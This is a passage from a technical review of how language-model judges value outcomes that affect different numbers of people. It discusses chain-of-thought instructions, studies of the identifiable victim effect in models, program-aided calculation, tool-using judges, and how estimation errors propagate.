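The written calculation also shows a reader what the decision depends on, which a score alone would not. More than half of the filter's total comes from the 5 percent chance of protecting 40,000 people. If that chance were below 1.25 percent, with the difference added to the chance of failure, the wells would have the higher expected value.

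Asking for a rating from 1 to 10 after the calculation can erase the difference between totals, because the judge may turn both 2,000 and 3,500 into a 7. To preserve that difference, a developer should use the totals as the answer, or at least require the verdict to follow from them.

### Three instructions that sound alike

The instruction "Think step by step" does not mention quantity, so a judge can follow it by writing about the misery of typhoid, the charity's reputation and the importance of compassion without ever comparing 2,000 with 40,000.

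The instruction "consider effectiveness" mentions a relevant factor but doesn't require a number. The judge can write that both programmes seem effective and then score them as it would have without the instruction.

The instruction "Compute the expected number of people protected under each option" requires a number for each option, so a reader can check whether the judge produced the numbers and whether its verdict agrees with them. The instruction works only if the prompt contains the necessary figures or the judge can estimate them. It also commits the judge to linear aggregation, in which each additional person protected counts as much as the first.

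Researchers and developers often describe all of these as chain-of-thought reasoning. The difference matters a great deal for the largest relevant experiment.

### Reasoning about one child and about millions

In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) studied the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one person with a name and a story than to a large group known only through statistics. The study ran ten experiments on 16 models from nine companies and collected 51,955 usable answers. In most of the experiments, the model reads that it has earned $5 for completing a survey and can donate any whole number of dollars to Save the Children. One version of the prompt describes a child such as Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faces severe hunger. The other describes food shortages affecting millions of people in Malawi, Zambia, Angola and Ethiopia.

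In the first experiment, the models gave an average of $4.06 to the identified child and $3.79 to the statistical victims. The standardised difference, d, was 0.22, where d is the gap between the two means divided by the spread of the individual answers. Results varied widely between models, with a d of 1.56 for Kimi K2.5, which favoured the identified child, and −0.85 for GPT-5.2, which favoured the statistical victims.

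The figures for single models can change greatly with sampling temperature. At temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives its most probable answer, GPT-OSS-120B slightly favoured the statistical victims (d = −0.39). At temperature 0.7, which lets answers vary, it strongly favoured the identified child (d = 2.64).

A later experiment, with 8,238 trials, compared four instructions about reasoning.

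| Instruction | Mean gift to identified child | Mean gift to statistical victims | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| "Standard" step-by-step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Empathetic | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Utilitarian | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Raiyan concludes that ordinary step-by-step reasoning nearly triples the effect and that only utilitarian reasoning reliably removes it. The remaining −0.05 is not significantly different from zero. The standard instruction raised gifts to the identified child by 26 cents and gifts to the statistical victims by 1 cent. The utilitarian instruction raised them by 15 and 40 cents respectively, so it closed the gap while increasing both gifts, which the effect sizes alone don't show.

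The label "standard" is misleading, however, because that prompt told the models to consider effectiveness. It asked them to think about the situation, the impact of the donation, "how many people could be helped, and the most effective use of charitable dollars", and the gap grew. The experiment had no condition that simply said "think step by step", so it can't show what that instruction does.

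The utilitarian prompt told the model to consider lives saved per dollar, marginal utility, cost-effectiveness and how to maximise total welfare, but the descriptions of the victims gave no costs or survival rates from which to calculate these. A model could invent the figures, or it could skip the calculation and follow the prompt's moral instruction, since telling it to maximise total welfare amounts to telling it not to favour Rokia for her story. The result is therefore good evidence that the wording of the prompt can remove the gap, but weak evidence that calculation removed it.

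Another experiment in the series makes it less likely that mentioning effectiveness is enough. Its prompt called favouring identifiable victims irrational and told the models to give where they could do the most good. The models still favoured identifiable victims, with a d of 0.27, compared with 0.35 and 0.30 for two prompts that only described the bias.

It's also unclear how much the models reasoned before they gave an amount. The prompt included an instruction to think first, but it also required an exact format, with the donation on the first line and a brief explanation on the last. A non-reasoning model that followed this format wrote nothing before it chose the amount. Raiyan suggests that step-by-step prompts let a model pile up emotional justifications, each reinforcing the next, but acknowledges that nobody has yet checked this against the reasoning the models produced. Such models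 may have produced no reasoning to check, and the wording of the instruction itself could have changed the amount they gave.

Every experiment after the first also told the model to act as a participant in an economics study and answer "naturally and honestly as a person would". A model that shows a human bias under this instruction may be following the instruction. Developers seldom give a model judge such a role, and they could easily rerun the four prompts without it.

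The large number of trials is not a reason for great confidence either, because most of them repeat a small set of prompts on the same 16 models. Some of the reported significance tests appear to treat those repetitions as independent. Sixteen models is also a modest sample, given how much they disagree.

### Teaching, arithmetic and the human results

The design comes from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), which reports field experiments on charitable giving. Teaching people about the identifiable victim effect, or priming them to think analytically with a set of arithmetic problems, reduced gifts to identifiable victims but did not raise gifts to statistical ones. If deliberation works this way, a correction based on calculation could make a judge more consistent by making it give less weight to the single case.

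Raiyan repeated both manipulations. In the teaching experiment, the models read that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics, with the example of a child who fell into a well in Texas. When a follow-up question asked about the effect, the models nearly always recognised it. Teaching left gifts to the identified child unchanged and cut gifts to the statistical victims by 18 cents, so the gap grew from 36 to 54 cents. Raiyan presents this as a close match to the human result, but the direction is different. People in the original study gave less to the identified victim, whereas the models gave less to the group they had just learned that people neglect. (A summary table in the paper lists the effect as falling from 0.35 to 0.19 after teaching. This conflicts with the widening gap, and 0.19 seems to be the size of the drop in gifts to the statistical victims.)

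In the priming experiment, before each donation decision, the model either solved five arithmetic problems or gave one-word emotional reactions to things such as a newborn kitten. The mean gift to the identified child was $2.84 after the arithmetic and $3.35 after the emotional exercise, while gifts to statistical victims hardly differed. Raiyan credits arithmetic with an 84 percent reduction in the effect, but every trial included one of the exercises, so the comparison can't show whether arithmetic reduced the effect or the emotional exercise increased it. The corresponding gift in the reasoning experiment, where the models did neither exercise, was $3.00. This is between the other two amounts, which suggests that both exercises may have mattered.

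The human findings are in doubt. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the original study and records it as a failure. In that 2023 attempt, Maier, Wong and Feldman found no identifiable victim effect. The upper limit of their 95 percent interval was 0.3 percent of the variation in giving. Their donations were hypothetical, so the effect may still exist when people give real money. But the models' donations were hypothetical too, so the null result is the closer comparison. The human studies therefore don't support a firm prediction about how calculation affects a judge.

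### What a gift of up to $5 can measure

One experiment in the series looks like a direct test of scope. Raiyan varied the number of hungry children from a single child to 3 million over 2,492 trials. The mean gift fell from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for 3 million, a scope exponent of about −0.02. Another experiment compared one child with a group of eight, each with a full personal description, and the mean gift was about $3.59 for both. Raiyan calls this "perfect quantity neglect" and says a rational agent would give more as the number of victims rises.

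That standard is wrong for this question. A $5 donation buys about the same amount of food whether one child is hungry or 3 million are. Someone who values every child equally, and regards a million starving children as a million times as bad as one, therefore has no reason to give more of the $5 to the larger crisis. Giving the same amount regardless of a crisis's size is compatible with any scope exponent, including 1.

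The $5 limit alone would hide most of any increase in gifts with the number of children. The mean gift for one child was $3.29, so the mean for 3 million could rise to $5 at most, which gives an exponent of 0.03. The limit is a weaker explanation for the fall in gifts, but the single child in the sample prompt had a name and an age (Amara, 6) and the large groups did not, so some of the drop could again be due to the identifiable victim effect. The fitted curve explained only 6 percent of the variation in gifts.

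This also limits what the utilitarian prompt achieved. It produced nearly equal gifts for one girl and for millions of people, as would a judge that ignored numbers entirely. To test whether reasoning about welfare per dollar corrects scope errors, a researcher would have to pair each of the four instructions with several numbers of victims and ask for the value of each outcome on a scale with no upper limit.

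In a more informative comparison, the models could split $5 between the two causes or keep some of it. On average, they gave $2.47 to Rokia and $1.28 to a general fund for the crisis, and kept the rest. Side-by-side presentation greatly improved Marks and Vollberg's ratings of money, but it did not make these models prefer the larger cause. A donor might reasonably favor Rokia, though, if they think a gift to a specific child is more certain to reach someone.

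### Giving the model a decision procedure

A developer can leave less to the model by prompting it separately for each part of the calculation. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), short for "Decision-making Large Language Model assistant", does this in four steps. The model first lists the unknown factors that could affect the result, such as the weather or demand, and the values each might take. It then judges how likely those values are. Next, it ranks sampled combinations of an action and a state of the world, and the method fits a utility function to the rankings. Finally, the method averages each action's utility over the possible states and picks the action with the highest average.

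The tasks were choosing which crop to plant, given a report on agricultural markets, and which stock to buy, given past prices. Liu and colleagues report an increase in accuracy of "up to 40%" over competing methods. Accuracy is the share of problems in which the method picked the option that turned out best. The 40% is the largest improvement in any comparison, so a typical improvement is smaller. Accuracy is also a noisy measure of how well the model reasoned, because a good decision can turn out badly, particularly with stocks.

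DeLLMa does not by itself correct scope errors. In its ranking step, the model compares whole outcomes, and a judge with a low exponent makes scope errors in such comparisons. The harm is limited with crops and stocks because money provides a common measure. In a comparison between blindness and fever, the fitted utilities would include the judge's compression, and the final step would correctly average the wrong values. To avoid this, the unit values would have to come from one-person comparisons.

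### Prompting compared with training

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models carry out an expected-value calculation when the prompt supplies all the values. It used 200 cases from 20 public datasets covering subjects such as medicine, finance and education. In each case, the model had to estimate the probability of an event and then decide whether to act.

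Acting unnecessarily costs c_FP (the cost of a false positive), and failing to act when the event happens costs c_FN (the cost of a false negative). If the event has probability p, the expected costs are

Acting: (1 − p) × c_FP

Holding back: p × c_FN

The two are equal when

p = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

so the model should act whenever the probability is at or above this threshold. One case concerns a student who has failed every course so far. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a preventable dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold is 100/1,100, or about 9 percent. A model that puts the chance of dropping out at 30 percent should compare an expected cost of 70 for acting with 300 for holding back, and offer support.

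Yamin and colleagues tested six small models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, and worded each decision in eight ways, including as a bet, an insurance purchase and a plain statement of costs. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probabilities they had just stated. With a chain-of-thought prompt to estimate the probability, match the payoffs to the actions and compare expected values, the three most capable models contradicted themselves in only 5 to 8 percent of cases. The smaller ones still did so in 15 to 50 percent, and a worked example in the prompt did not solve the problem for them.

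The team then fine-tuned the models on examples in which the action followed from the model's own probability. Those trained to write out the calculation became the most consistent. On wordings like those in training, the three strongest erred less than 2 percent of the time. Performance carried over well to new subjects but less well to new kinds of payoff. When training left out a whole class of wordings, three of the six models did worse on that class than they had untrained with the chain-of-thought prompt. A model can evidently learn to fill in a familiar calculation without learning to recognise it in an unfamiliar description. For a fairly capable judge, then, a prompt that spells out the steps gives most of the benefit, and training on a narrow set of formats can make the judge worse on others.

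More worryingly, the models' probability estimates changed when the prompt mentioned costs, even though the evidence about each case stayed the same. With chain-of-thought prompting or a worked example, the estimates moved roughly 0.10 to 0.27 more than random variation would produce. If the stakes move a judge's estimate of a rare outcome from 0.1 to 0.3, that outcome will contribute three times as much to the total as it should, even if the judge multiplies correctly. Fine-tuning on short answers reduced the excess movement to between 0.02 and 0.12. A developer who can't train the judge can at least ask for probabilities in a separate prompt that leaves out the number of people affected, then include those probabilities in the prompt that asks for the calculation.

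Yamin and colleagues also removed one or both costs from half of the problems and inserted an irrelevant sentence of the same length. A coherent model should then respond that it lacks the information to decide. When they answered directly, the untrained models identified which costs, if any, were missing on only 11 to 43 percent of items. Chain-of-thought prompts and worked examples raised this figure, especially for the larger models, but never above 87 percent. After training on short answers, it was 85 percent for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93 percent for the rest. The same weakness would matter under a prompt like Raiyan's utilitarian one, because a judge that has to work out lives saved per dollar may produce a figure even when no costs are given.

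All of these results measure coherence between a model's probabilities and its decisions, so a model that gives a healthy patient a 90 percent chance of illness and acts accordingly gets a perfect score. Each decision is also a simple choice between two actions with two costs, and the tests included no frontier models.

### Models trained to reason

Many current models write long reasoning before they answer, even when not instructed to. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared these reasoning models with conversational ones on choices between gambles. They measured the choices of 20 models and 360 people against those of an imaginary agent who always takes the option with the higher expected payoff.

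The frontier reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro) behaved much like that agent, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. The conversational models had correlations below 0.5 and often changed their choice when the researchers swapped the order of the gambles or described the same choice as a loss instead of a gain. People had a correlation of only 0.14, but the researchers had chosen gambles where people tend to depart from expected value. Training in mathematical reasoning seems to account for much of the difference between the models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while its mathematically trained version behaved like a reasoning model.

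The study also varied whether the model had to explain its choice. A one-sentence explanation usually brought choices closer to expected value than either a mathematical explanation or none. The reasoning models' choices changed little across these conditions. This is another sign that asking for mathematics doesn't guarantee a correct calculation, at least in models that don't already calculate by default.

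The models' choices also depended on how the prompt presented the odds. Some prompts stated a probability, such as a 70 percent chance of $100. Others listed past payoffs, from which the model had to work out the odds. Conversational models moved much further from expected value when they saw only the payoffs, while most reasoning models moved moderately. A judge reading a programme's track record must also work out the odds, so asking it to state the frequency first may help.

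The experiment used three basic pairs of gambles about money, so it provides limited evidence about judgments involving lives or suffering. Choosing the option with the higher expected payoff is also not always right, for example when that payoff is unlimited, as in the St. Petersburg game. Still, the results suggest that instructions to reason matter most for conversational models. A developer using a reasoning model as a judge has more to gain from specifying what to calculate than from telling it to reason.

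### Whether the calculation determines the verdict

A judge could write a correct calculation and then give a verdict that depends little on it. Several 2026 studies are relevant because they compare models' stated probabilities and values with their decisions.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models medical cases and asked them to diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer the decision. In separate prompts, they asked for the probability of the condition and the relative costs of a missed case, a false alarm and a deferral. They also inferred the costs that would best explain each model's decisions. The table shows how often each model chose the option with the lowest expected cost.

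| Model | Using the costs it stated | Using costs fitted to its decisions | Using fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match the decisions, but the stated costs do badly even allowing for that. Choosing at random among the three possible decisions would match a third of the time, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched less often. The models tended to exaggerate how much worse they considered a missed case than a false alarm.

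The last column supports writing down the intermediate numbers. When the prompt included the models' own earlier probability estimates, their decisions became much easier to explain as the result of one consistent calculation. The models also deferred less, as though the penalty for deferring had risen, even though the estimates contained no information about penalties. Adding a probability to a judge's reasoning can therefore change the trade-offs it makes as well as the accuracy of its arithmetic.

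Telling the models which costs to use usually moved the costs implied by their decisions towards the instructed ones, but some implied costs fell short or went too far, and a minority moved the wrong way. A judge given a unit value in its prompt may likewise fail to apply it.

Stated probabilities are more reliable than stated costs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models about cases from kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. Each case had 16 questions, some asking for probabilities and the rest for decisions. Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict the model's answers. For the most capable models it could, and a probability from a single question retained over 90 percent of that predictive power.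 Weaker models were less predictable and often applied a different threshold from the one in the prompt. For example, they were frequently more reluctant to act when the same decision was framed as a bet.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) applies a stricter test, based on the idea that a stated probability should contain all the relevant information the model uses in its decision. If the decision still helps predict the outcome after taking the stated probability into account, the model used information that the probability leaves out, so the probability cannot be the belief behind the action. Smolin and Wilder checked for such leftover information using their inferred beliefs and found little of it in capable models.

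Together these results suggest that, in a strong model's written calculation, the probabilities are more trustworthy than the values. The reverse would be more helpful for correcting scope errors, because the compression usually occurs in the values. None of the studies varied the number of people affected, so it remains untested whether a model bases its final verdict on the total it writes for a million people.

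The reasoning can also change the numbers. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times without naming a probability, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. A single written calculation reflects one of several lines of reasoning the judge could have produced, so averaging the probabilities from several independent runs is safer than relying on one.

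*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked when agents settled on one of four directions of movement. Before any reasoning, the agents gave the move they would eventually choose an average probability of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for an even spread. Their preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. In 37 percent of decisions, it settled before the reasoning first mentioned a move as a decision, so most choices were still open at that point. The reasoning may still have produced the early choices, through earlier sentences about the situation.

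A developer can test a particular judge more directly by editing its written calculation. The developer changes one number (say, from 40,000 people to 400), corrects the totals that depend on it, and has the model continue from there to a verdict. If the edit reverses which option has the larger total but the verdict stays the same, the calculation isn't determining the verdict. Running the same test with ratings instead of choices shows whether the final score still compresses large totals. If the judge fails, the developer can discard its verdict and compare the totals directly, or have a program compute them from the judge's inputs.

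## Handing the arithmetic to a calculator or program

A developer can take the multiplication away from the judge altogether. The judge fills in a form, and an ordinary program does the calculation. For each possible outcome of an option, the form asks for the unit (such as one person protected from typhoid), the unit value, the quantity and the probability. One more field names the aggregation rule, which must be the same for every option in a comparison. With linear aggregation, the program is short:

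```
for each option:
    outcomes = the fields the judge filled in
    stop if a field is empty or the probabilities don't add up to 1
    total = sum of (unit value × quantity × probability)
verdict = the option with the largest total
```

In the typhoid example, the program returns 2,000 for the wells, which have one outcome, and 3,500 for the filter, which has three. The unit value should still come from a separate prompt about a single case.

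The total can serve as the verdict, or it can go back to the judge for a final decision. If the score must be on a short scale, the program should do the conversion too. A base-10 logarithm turns 2,000 into 3.30 and 3,500 into 3.54, which keeps the order and lets anyone recover the totals. The program should convert only after it has multiplied each outcome's value by its probability and added the results, because averaging logarithms would penalise risky options.

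A judge is often unsure of its inputs, and a variant of the program accepts ranges:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw each uncertain input once from its range
    compute the total for every option
report each option's average total and how often it came first
```

Suppose the judge treats the filter's chance of protecting 40,000 people as equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent, with the chance of failure rising or falling to compensate. The filter's total then ranges from 1,500 to 5,500. Its average is still 3,500, but the wells have the higher total in about one draw in eight. An input that both options share, such as the value of protecting one person, should be drawn once per round and used for both. Separate draws would make the comparison look less certain than it is.

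The form also has to define what a range means. If a judge answers "1,000 to 100,000 people" and the program treats every number in between as equally likely, the average is 50,500. If the program instead treats every tenfold step as equally likely, the average is about 21,500.

### How much help models need with arithmetic

Leaving the calculation to a program became popular with program-aided language models. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a model turn word problems into Python code, which an interpreter ran. (Program-of-thought prompting, from the same year, works in much the same way, according to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024).) The team made school maths problems harder by replacing one number in each with a random number of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell from 65.6 to 23.1 percent with chain-of-thought prompting, but only from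 72.0 to 61.2 percent with programs. In 16 of 25 cases that the team inspected, the model's written reasoning was nearly the same for the small and the large numbers, so most of the errors came from the arithmetic.

Models have improved much since then, but mostly when they can reason before answering. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 97.8 percent of multiplications right with maximal reasoning and 14.2 percent with minimal reasoning. A right answer had to match the first 15 significant digits, which is far more precision than a comparison of health programmes needs. Approximate answers are easier. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave short multiplications to five small open models, which got between 25 and 61 percent exactly right. The wrong answers from one of them, Qwen3.5-2B, were off by an average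 of only 1.1 percent.

An error of that size would leave the filter's 3,500 far above the wells' 2,000, but a lost zero could reverse the order. If a judge writes that 5 percent of 40,000 is 200 instead of 2,000, the filter's total drops to 1,700. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found errors of this kind when they asked models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write just the answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made most of their mistakes by misaligning the numbers. Gemini typically shifted one number by one place, making it ten times too large. Such errors are much rarer with the shorter numbers that a judge handles, and newer models may make fewer of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying its answer. Having a program issue the verdict avoids both problems.

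A program therefore helps a capable judge mostly by ensuring that the multiplication happens and that nothing compresses the result afterwards. Poor arithmetic is a weak reason for such a judge to use one.

### What the program cannot repair

A program fixes multiplication errors and lost zeros. It also fixes mixed units if each number is entered with its unit. Suppose the form has a duration field but nowhere to enter the unit, and the judge enters 2 for the two-day fever in the earlier example. The program treats this as two years and values the fever programme at 500,000 healthy years instead of about 1,370. If the judge can enter "days" in a separate field, the program can convert the duration to years.

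A calculator or program does not detect a wrong unit value. Nor does it detect a misread quantity, as when the judge misses the words "in thousands" above a table and enters 5,000 people instead of 5 million. The developer can require the judge to quote the sentence that contains each quantity, and have the program check that the figure appears there. That would catch an invented number but not this error, because 5,000 is in the table. An unsuitable aggregation rule also goes undetected. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an interpreter executes a wrong program as written.

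How much a calculator helps depends on which of these errors is common. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), a test of everyday calculations, models scored roughly 45 to 63 percent. Rounding problems made up 34.7 percent of the failures and calculation errors another 33.4 percent, so a calculator could plausibly have prevented many of them. But in *TPS-CalcBench* (2026), a test of engineering problems on heat shields for hypersonic vehicles, a calculator raised the overall score by only 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for Claude Sonnet. The gains were mainly in calculation accuracy, and the models chose the right formula no more often. Valuing outcomes is probably closer to the engineering case, because the multiplication is simple and the hard part is deciding what to multiply.

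One reason to prefer a fixed program over one that the judge writes each time is that a judge writing its own code can use a different formula for each option, or cap the result at 10 because scores usually stop there. The developer only has to check a fixed program's formula once.

### Evidence from judges that use tools

The evidence on tool-using judges comes mostly from tasks with checkable answers, such as maths, code and factual claims. It doesn't show whether tools correct scope errors in value judgments.

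*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews judges that gather evidence or run checks before they decide. Among 34 judges with tools, code execution and search were the most common. Judges use the tools to look up facts, extract evidence from logs or images, test whether an answer is correct, and interact with software to see what it does. Some judges then combine the results of several checks by formula, for instance by adding up approvals from separate verifiers. These judges are the most similar to the structured form, though they add up evidence about an answer's quality rather than value across people.

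You et al. found no consistent advantage for judges that use tools. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired answers, four of the five they compared scored between 50 and 67 percent, while three judges that only reason in text scored between 70 and 74 percent. The fifth judge with tools, TIR-Judge, scored 84 percent. The judges use different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools.

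*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison. Its system first decides which tools suit the two answers it is comparing. It can check facts by web search, run code, or check maths by running code. A language model then reads the results and picks the better answer. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary judge decides. The table shows how often judges based on GPT-4o reached the correct verdict, where guessing would score 50 percent.

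| Task | Ordinary judge | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |
| Maths (RewardMATH), simple prompt | 75% | 93% |
| Maths (RewardMATH), detailed prompt | 88% | 93% |

The programming result is less impressive than it looks because running the code removed a bias as well as adding information. The ordinary judge tended to prefer faulty code written by GPT-4 to correct solutions from the original dataset, so it did worse than chance. On factual answers, a better prompt alone achieved most of the tools' improvement. On a set of school maths problems that GPT-4o had previously got wrong, the detailed prompt without tools did better than every version with tools. Tools also lowered accuracy by up to 9 points on simple programming tasks, where ordinary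 judges were already nearly perfect.

Access to tools alone was not enough. Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o code execution and search without the steps that select a tool and organise its results, and saw no notable improvement on any of the four datasets they tried.

In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained TIR-Judge to decide when to write and run Python. They used about 26,000 preference pairs and rewarded the judge for picking the right answer with working code and at most three tool calls. The trained judges beat strong text-only reasoning judges by up to 6.4 percent when rating answers one at a time and 7.7 percent when comparing pairs.

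Most of the improvement came from training. On a benchmark of answers with known correctness, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model picked the better of two answers 65.5 percent of the time without code and 65.7 percent with it. A version trained without examples from a stronger model reached 75.7 percent. When the untrained model rated answers one at a time, access to code lowered its accuracy from 61.1 to 56.7 percent. Xu and colleagues also ran the same training with code execution disabled. Compared with these text-only judges, the judges with code did better on reasoning and following instructions but slightly worse on chat and safety.

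In training, a correct verdict on a prompt about safety or general helpfulness earned the full reward if the judge had not used a tool, and a tenth of it if the judge had. This discourages unnecessary tool calls, but a question about which of two programmes does more good may look more like a helpfulness prompt than a maths problem. A judge trained this way could therefore learn to skip the calculation where a scope error is likely. A developer can avoid this by making the calculation a fixed step.

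### When the judge has the last word

If the program's total returns to the judge for a final verdict, the scope error can return with it. The judge may read "3,500", form its own impression of the typhoid programmes, and answer with a mixture of the two. Suppose it gives the total a weight of w and its direct impression a weight of 1 − w, averaging them on a logarithmic scale. The total grows in proportion to n and the impression grows as n^ρ, so the exponent of the final verdict is

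w + (1 − w)ρ

With equal weights and ρ = 0.2, the exponent is 0.6. A thousandfold increase in the number of people then multiplies the verdict by about 63.

Studies of factual and mathematical questions differ on how often models override a tool. In *When to Trust Tools?* (2026), which tested four models on four difficult datasets, at least 15 percent of each model's errors on each dataset were cases where it ignored a correct tool result. Four other models, tested in *MemToC* (2026), deferred too readily. They followed a correct tool result in 86 to 93 percent of cases, but they also repeated the tool's answer in 78 to 86 percent of cases where both it and their own answer were wrong. Models can also notice a problem and still accept the wrong result. When two Qwen models in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) adopted a corrupted result from code, their reasoning mentioned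 a conflict in at least 88 percent of runs.

A judge of outcomes can go wrong either by overriding the calculated total or by deferring to it. Overriding can reintroduce the compression, while a judge that defers is unlikely to notice from the total that a quantity was misread. Models may also override more often on value judgments than on factual questions, since they can treat their own impression as a legitimate part of the answer. When Yamin, Tang and colleagues told models which costs to use in medical decisions, the models' choices did not always reflect them.

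Still, removing the judge from the last step also removes a safeguard, because the judge may catch that the total leaves out something important, such as the side effects of a treatment. A developer can keep this safeguard by letting the judge object to a field but not change the total. The judge has to say which entry is wrong or missing and supply a correction, such as "the quantity should be 5 million", and the program then recomputes. An objection that the total seems too high is not specific enough. If the judge objects to simply adding up benefits across people, it can challenge the aggregation rule openly, and any change then applies to every option.

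If the judge gives its verdict after seeing the total, a developer can measure how much compression returns by varying only the quantity and asking for the verdict on a ratio scale with no upper limit. Under linear aggregation, the program's total is proportional to the quantity, which corresponds to an exponent of 1, so any lower exponent in the verdicts comes from the judge's step from total to verdict.

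## How errors pass through a calculation and what selection does to them

A calculation carries the errors in its inputs through to the total. With linear aggregation, the total for a single outcome is

T = v × n × p

where v is the unit value, n the quantity and p the probability. The errors are easier to follow in logarithms, because multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms:

ln T = ln v + ln n + ln p

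The variance of the error in ln T is the sum of the three variances plus twice the covariances, which are positive when two errors tend to go in the same direction:

Var(ln T) = Var(ln v) + Var(ln n) + Var(ln p) + 2 × [Cov(ln v, ln n) + Cov(ln v, ln p) + Cov(ln n, ln p)]

An input is uncertain by a factor of 2 if the standard deviation of its logarithmic error is ln 2, or about 0.69. If these errors follow a normal distribution, about two thirds of such estimates fall between half and twice the true value. When all three inputs are uncertain by a factor of 2 and their errors are independent, the standard deviation for the total is √3 × 0.69, or about 1.2, which makes the total uncertain by a factor of e^1.2, or about 3.3. This is less than 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 because an overestimate of one input often partly offsets an underestimate of another.

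A quantity known exactly adds nothing to the variance. If the number of people is known and only the unit value and the probability are uncertain, the factor drops from 3.3 to about 2.7. Developers should therefore take the number of people from reliable data when they can, instead of asking the judge to estimate it.

Correlated errors make the total error larger. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in each pair of inputs, the factor rises from 3.3 to 5.5, and with perfect correlation it reaches 8. A judge that fills in every field in one prompt may well produce correlated errors. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues found that models' probability estimates moved when the prompt mentioned costs, so a judge that exaggerates how bad an outcome is may also exaggerate how likely it is. This is another reason to ask for severity and probability in separate prompts.

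A bias in a unit value changes every total calculated from it by the same factor. If the judge sets the value of preventing one fever at three times the correct figure, the total for every fever programme is also tripled, whether the programme reaches a thousand people or five million, and repeating the calculation doesn't remove the error. The bias cancels when the judge compares two fever programmes, but not when it compares fever with blindness. In the earlier example, a threefold bias raises the fever total from about 1,370 healthy years to 4,110, still below the 5,700 for sight, while a fivefold bias raises it to 6,850 and reverses the ranking.

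### When splitting the judgment reduces error

Direct scoring also has errors, so the calculation only needs to have smaller ones. Suppose idealized judgment is proportional to quantity, and a judge with a scope exponent of 0.2 compares two outcomes, one affecting R times as many people as the other. Direct scoring understates the ratio of their values by a factor of R^0.8.

The calculation replaces this systematic error with random error. If each total is independently uncertain by a factor of 3.3, the ratio between them is uncertain by a factor of e^(1.2 × √2), or about 5.5. The error from direct scoring, R^0.8, reaches the same size at R ≈ 8. So the calculation is usually more accurate when one outcome affects more than about eight times as many people as the other, and direct scoring is usually more accurate below that. Knowing the quantities exactly would lower this threshold to about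 six. Random error in the direct scores, which this comparison leaves out, would lower it further.

Experiments on people show a similar pattern. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave factual questions to 151 students at the Wharton School. Some students estimated directly how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969 (the answer was 1.8 billion). Others estimated the parts, such as the population, the share of people who smoked, how much they smoked a day and how many cigarettes a pound of tobacco makes. The researchers measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so a perfect estimate scores 1.

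The study made 13 comparisons across three groups of students and five questions. Estimates from parts were significantly more accurate in nine comparisons and slightly worse in one. On the tobacco question, the median error fell from a factor of 103 to 2.1 in one group, but only from 9.0 to 5.7 in another. Students could judge the number of families in the country fairly well directly, and their median error on that question was between 1.2 and 1.4 with either method. The hardest question asked how many postcards high-school students had sent in for a radio contest, and even with decomposition the median answer was off by a factor of at least 148.

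In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) asked when decomposition fails. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and gave them ten problems, four with small answers and six with answers in the millions or more. The table gives the average error, expressed as the same kind of ratio.

| Problem | Correct answer | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
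| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
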